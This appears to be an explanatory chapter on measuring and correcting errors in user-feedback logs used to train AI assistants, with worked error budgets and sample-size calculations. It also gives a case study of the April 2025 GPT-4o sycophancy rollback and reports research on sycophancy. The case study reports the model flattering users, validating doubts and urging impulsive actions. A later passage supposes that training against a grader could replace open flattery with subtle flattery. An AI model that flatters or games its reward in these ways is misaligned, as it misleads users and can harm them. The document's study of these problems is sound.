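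Some pairs will change order by chance, so the team should also retrain one version from a different random start. If that reverses 5% of pairs and a longer time limit reverses 18%, most of the changes come from the limit. If the longer answer moves ahead in nine out of ten reversed pairs, the time limit affects how much code the assistant writes, and the team has to choose a limit based on its target quantity.

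## Combining the errors, correcting them and testing the trained assistant

A developer who has checked a log for each kind of error still has to decide whether to train on it. Two large errors can cancel each other out, and a small error can reverse the ranking of two answer styles that are nearly equal in quality. An error budget measures every error by the number of points it shifts the comparison between two styles.

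### Building an error budget

The developer starts with the log as the pipeline prepares it for training, then replaces one flawed part at a time with something better from the reference subsample and compares the styles again after each step. In this invented example, the percentages are shares of positive judgements, and both styles answer the same mix of prompts:

| Data | Plain | Warm | Warm minus plain | Error removed |
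|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log, as processed for training | 60% | 76% | +16 | |
| Labels that people rebuild from the raw events | 61% | 75% | +14 | Processing: 2 |
| The same users' considered judgements instead of their taps | 56% | 65% | +9 | Measurement, with specification: 5 |
| Considered judgements from a random sample of users, whether or not they tapped | 52% | 53% | +1 | Nonresponse: 8 |
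| The same, plus the people and tasks missing from the log | 51% | 49% | −2 | Coverage: 3 |

The last row gives the target quantity, where plain answers lead by 2 points. The log is off by 18 points in favour of warm answers, and nonresponse accounts for the largest part of that error.

Coverage accounts for only 3 points, but here that is enough to change which style leads. If the original model writes both styles equally often and β is 0.1, training on the figures in the fourth row raises the share of warm answers from 50% to 60%, while training on those in the last row lowers it to 31%.

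All four errors in the example favour warm answers, but in a real log some may count against them. If nonresponse adds 8 points to the lead of warm answers and coverage error subtracts 7, the lead in the log is only 1 point too high. If a developer corrects the nonresponse perfectly but leaves the coverage error, the lead is 7 points too low.

The total of 18 points doesn't depend on the order of the steps, but the split does, because the errors interact. Suppose that warmth impresses people who tap more than it impresses other users. After the processing repair, the lead of warm answers might look like this:

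| | Users who reacted | Random sample of users |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | +14 | +3 |
| Considered judgements | +9 | +1 |

The split between measurement and nonresponse error depends on which is corrected first. Replacing the taps with better judgements first, as in the budget above, attributes 5 points to measurement and 8 to nonresponse. Replacing the people first, by getting a random sample of users to tap, attributes 2 points to measurement and 11 to nonresponse. Both splits are correct because they apply to developers in different situations. Better judgements remove 5 points of error for a developer who hears only from people who react, and 2 points for one who already asks a random sample.

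The Shapley value, which averages over every possible order, would attribute 3.5 points to measurement and 9.5 to nonresponse. With four components, it requires 16 versions of the data, some of which can't exist because people who have never used the assistant have left no taps to repair. It is usually more practical to follow the order in which the developer would make the repairs, and to report that order with the results.

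### What the judgements cost

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level, a developer needs about this many judged answers for each style:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For the target's 51% and 49%, that comes to about 9,800 answers per style, or 19,600 in all. Judging them at five minutes each takes about 1,600 hours.

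Finding out that the log is wrong takes far fewer judgements than finding out which style is better. About 120 judged answers per style are enough to distinguish a true lead of 2 points for plain answers from the log's 16-point lead for warm ones, if the log is large enough to have almost no sampling error. A developer can learn in a day or two that a log is misleading and still not know which style is better. If a few hundred judgements suggest that the two are close, it may be wiser to stop there and make sure training favours neither.

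Pairing reduces the number of judgements needed. If the same person judges a plain and a warm answer to each prompt, and the two verdicts differ for 20% of prompts, about 3,900 pairs (7,800 judgements) are enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares two models' safety results with an exact paired McNemar test, which counts only the prompts on which the results differ. However, a human judge who sees both answers may notice things that a user who sees only one would not.

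A biased log can also make the estimate from the reference subsample more precise. The developer has the reward model score every answer, compares the judged sample's average score with the average for all answers, and adjusts the sample's result for any difference. This cancels any constant bias in the scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the judgements, the number of judged answers needed per style falls by a quarter, from 9,800 to about 7,400.

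Estimating a single component of the error requires its own sample-size calculation. If the log misses 30% of use, a coverage error of 3 points means that the lead of warm answers differs by 10 points between covered and missing use (3/0.3). In the example, warm answers lead by 1 point in covered use and trail by 9 points in missing use. Detecting that difference takes about 785 judged answers for each style in each group, or 3,140 in all. Most of the expense will probably come from finding the people whom the log misses.

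Meta already collects judgements on a large scale for its video recommendations. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears in randomly chosen viewing sessions and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's engineers weight the replies to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then train a small additional layer of the ranking model on them.

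According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, Meta's survey collects thousands of replies a day. Meta's older rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the interests they identified were wrong. At 3,000 replies a day, collecting 19,600 judgements would take about a week. But viewers reply on the spot, so the survey can't detect later regret, and judging a medical or legal answer takes longer than rating a video.

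### Who judges, and how they err

The reference method has errors too, and they appear in the budget as errors in the log. If the judges overrate warm answers by 3 points, the last row of the example will show warm answers 1 point ahead, and the log will seem wrong by 15 points instead of 18. Random mistakes make differences harder to detect. If the judges reverse 10% of verdicts at random, the 2-point lead shrinks to 1.6 points, and the developer needs 15,300 answers per style instead of 9,800.

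Users know what they wanted and what happened afterwards, while experts know whether the answer was correct. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose but can't tell whether the patient understood the instructions. Experts can also write a standard for others to apply. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut by 65–80% the share of responses that fell short of its desired behaviour.

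Paid or volunteer judges vary in reliability, and a developer can't easily identify the reliable ones in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how consistently they rated harm. They suggest repeating 5% of items as a check that takes little extra work. In a sample of 19,600 judgements, 980 repeats would be enough to estimate the share of verdicts that change to within about 3 percentage points.

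A language model can judge far more answers for the same money, but it may make more mistakes where users' feedback is most useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two revisions of an answer, only one of which had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with a user's feedback. If a developer used such a model as the reference, some of what users had noticed would be mistaken for noise in the log.

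When people and a model disagree, either may be wrong. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people checked factual claims that a grading model with web access had already checked, and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more of the real errors than the people did. An auditor should also have an expert review some of the agreements, since people and models can accept the same plausible mistake.

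### Choosing a correction

| Choice | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the log | Most of the error comes from who reacts or who uses the product, and the developer has measured this for each style | The weights don't change what a tap means |
| Model the noise | The developer knows how often labels are wrong for each style | The error rates change with the interface or the assistant |
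| Constrain the reward with other objectives | The log is informative about one quality, such as tone, and other rewards cover the rest | The other rewards are too weak |
| Use the log only to select data or to monitor | Reactions show where to look but not which answer is better | Failures that users don't notice stay hidden |
| Reject the log | It ranks styles wrongly and the developer can't measure why | The developer loses real information about users |

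Reweighting would address nonresponse, the largest error in the invented example. Even with perfect weights, warm answers would keep a lead of 3 points, because that is their lead when a random sample of users taps. The developer would still have to deal with measurement and coverage errors.

Modelling the noise works best when a program causes the errors, because the developer can test the program. In the earlier example, the program detected half of the complaints about plain answers and a fifth of those about warm ones. Dividing the recorded rates of 15% and 6% by these detection rates gives the true complaint rate of 30% for both styles. Using one average detection rate for both styles would still have made warm answers look better.

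When a developer combines the log with other rewards, the weight the log can safely have depends on those rewards. A reward model fitted to the invented log scores warm answers 0.75 higher than plain ones, and one fitted to the target scores them 0.08 lower. If the log has weight w and the other reward has weight 1 − w, the combination favours plain answers only if

0.75w < 0.08(1 − w)

which means that w must be below about 10%. If the other reward scored warm answers 0.5 lower, w could be as high as 40%. A weight that is safe for warmth may therefore be unsafe for length or agreement. An alternative is to remove answers that fail checks of accuracy and safety and let the log choose among the rest. The log can then still select a worse answer, but not one that the checks would have caught.

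Errors in a log matter less when the log is used only to select data, because the labels come from another source. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update of ChatGPT's models, includes a test built from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. A grading model with web access checks each new answer, so a user's mistaken flag only adds an unnecessary question to the test.

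On these conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. A test built from older models' failures can make a newer model look better than it is, because those failures were partly due to chance. But the reduction was also about 60% on prompts representative of ordinary fact-heavy conversations, so this effect was probably small. A more serious limitation is that users can flag only the errors they notice.

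A developer can reject part of a log and keep the rest. For example, they might train on reactions to code, where tests can reveal the mistakes, and exclude reactions to advice about relationships. Whichever parts they keep, they should estimate the correction on one half of the reference subsample and check the corrected ranking on the other half. Using the same data for both would make the corrected ranking look more accurate than it is, because the check would reuse the chance errors in the estimate.

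### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update of GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

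Before launch, the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In small A/B tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

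Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and launched the update.

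The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of flattery. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

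The rollback restored a version from late March that employees called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why the A/B tests gave no warning

Thumbs were part of both the training reward and the A/B test. If training exploits an error in users' reactions, a test that counts the same reactions will show the result as an improvement. In the invented example, the original assistant writes equal numbers of plain and warm answers, so 68% of reactions in the log are positive. Training on the log with β = 0.1 makes nearly every answer warm, and the positive share rises to 76%. Approval as measured by the target quantity falls from 50% to 49%. A larger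 A/B test would make the 8-point gain look more certain without removing the error.

Other measures help only if their errors differ from those in thumbs ratings, and flattery can raise return visits and side-by-side preferences too. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI's process involves hundreds of signals, but if all the favourable ones share an error, they are hardly better evidence than one. Trusting an impression over the numbers still feels risky because, as Interconnects points out, strange models are common during development.

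It is not clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. This resembles the calculation with w above, in which a log that is harmless at a weight of 5% reverses the ranking at 15%. OpenAI also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

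OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but separate tests can't reveal an effect that appears only in combination. To separate the effects of three changes, a developer would need eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. With just two extra versions, the old model with the thumbs reward and the full update without it, OpenAI could at least have measured the reward's effect in each setting.

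There is also evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Its three tests measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, mirrors the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

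After learning to imitate example answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training, in all nine combinations of model and test. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase in the opinion test came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after which OLMo 3 mirrored the user's opinion 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8% after preference training.

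These models learned from fixed sets of preferences rather than live reactions, so the results provide little evidence of how strongly thumbs ratings affect an assistant. They also don't explain a sudden change between two versions of GPT-4o that had the same early training. But they show why an auditor needs to measure a behaviour both before and after training on the log. Without the first measurement, the auditor could blame the log for a habit the assistant already had.

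### Testing with evidence that training didn't use

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it might let volunteers try models early. The first two changes address the failure directly. Volunteers could help find problems, but people who sign up to test ChatGPT probably like it more than most users do, so their average approval would have a coverage error.

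For GPT-5, OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. On test conversations resembling real traffic, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model in ChatGPT. In early A/B tests, OpenAI scored a random sample of live answers and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

The random sample improves on thumbs ratings by avoiding their nonresponse error. But using the same score as both reward and test repeats the earlier problem. If the grader misses subtle flattery, training can replace open flattery with subtle flattery, and the measured rate will fall even though the model still flatters users. OpenAI does not say whether a different grader scored the tests. People who hadn't seen the grader's scores could judge a few hundred answers from each model to check whether flattery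 fell.

An outside audit is more independent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports one that compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both the ChatGPT interface and the API, the connection that developers use. Two research assistants graded 20-turn conversations in each of 14 scenarios. When the auditors retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. Results from the API may therefore not apply to the chat product, or to the same API a few months later.

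Independent tests can also give conflicting results. In a test with simulated users who steer conversations towards self-harm, 96.7% of messages from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

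The offline and online results could both be right. Suppose one live message in 10,000 comes from a conversation as difficult as those in the offline test, and violations occur only in those conversations. The models would then differ by fewer than seven violations per million messages, and an online experiment would need about 2.4 million messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the experiment was smaller than that, the fact that it found no increase is weak evidence against the offline result.

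A developer also needs to find problems that no test covers. One way is to have people read random pairs of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and describe the differences. If a new habit appears in 2% of the new version's answers, reading 150 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, though the reader still has to recognise it as a habit. The developer can then count how often it appears in a larger sample.

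Measures that are not part of the reward are useful for the same reason. Cursor found this with its count of edits, and Meta's character team found it with prompts from internal testers. A team should decide which results can stop a launch before it sees any of them. Otherwise, if it gets one bad result and twenty good ones, it will be tempted to explain the bad one away.

### Whether to train on user signals at all

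OpenAI has said too little for outsiders to tell whether it removed the thumbs reward, corrected it or gave it less weight. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term. OpenAI lists information that users provide or generate among the training data for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6, but doesn't specify whether thumbs still contribute to a reward.

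People who favour training on live signals argue that the alternatives are unrealistic. An annotator who compares two travel plans isn't going on the trip, and a simulated user has only the goals its prompt describes. Real users also notice things that models miss. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests on complaints from real conversations, a small Qwen model fixed 53% of the problems when given the complaint and 26% without it, although the automatic verdicts behind these figures were unreliable.

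However, realistic feedback isn't always suitable for training. Before running those tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model judge whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It judged that only 47.9% should. The others were like the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That is useful information about one person, but an assistant that learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse for most people.

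A second position is that user signals are suitable for selecting data and monitoring a product, but not for reinforcement learning. Meta's character team reached this conclusion about its models of thumbs ratings and continued use. Liu and colleagues, whose mixed results also suggest this, describe feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a learning signal.

Using A/B tests to choose between versions of an assistant is also a form of optimisation. OpenAI used them to pick the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from a handful of candidates, so user signals would have favoured that version even without a thumbs reward in training. Choosing among five versions is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, because it can exploit only the errors that distinguish those five. But if a company repeats the choice every few weeks and builds each version on the last winner, the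 assistant can still drift a long way in the direction of the error.

The most cautious position is that nobody understands the risks well enough to train on these signals. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, took this view after the GPT-4o episode, writing that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Two experiments described earlier support this concern. In one, standard tests barely detected that an assistant had learned to encourage harm among a few simulated users. In the other, Meta's safety reward did not fully offset the bias of hearts.

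A developer who leaves out user signals depends more on annotators and language models, whose judgements have their own errors, and may undervalue qualities that users care about. For example, Fortune reported that users protested against the retirement of GPT-4o partly because they found its successor cold. Some of the warmth they missed may have been flattery, but some may belong in the target.

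These positions differ mainly on whether a developer can detect a differential error before it does much harm, and that depends on the task. For code, tests and later bug reports provide reference judgements fairly easily, so a developer can train on user signals and check the result after each round. For personal advice, the harm may be rare and the user may never recognise it. If a serious problem affects one conversation in 1,000 and training doubles that rate, a developer would have to judge about 23,500 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A developer who can't judge that many has a good reason to use reactions to personal advice only to find conversations that experts should read.
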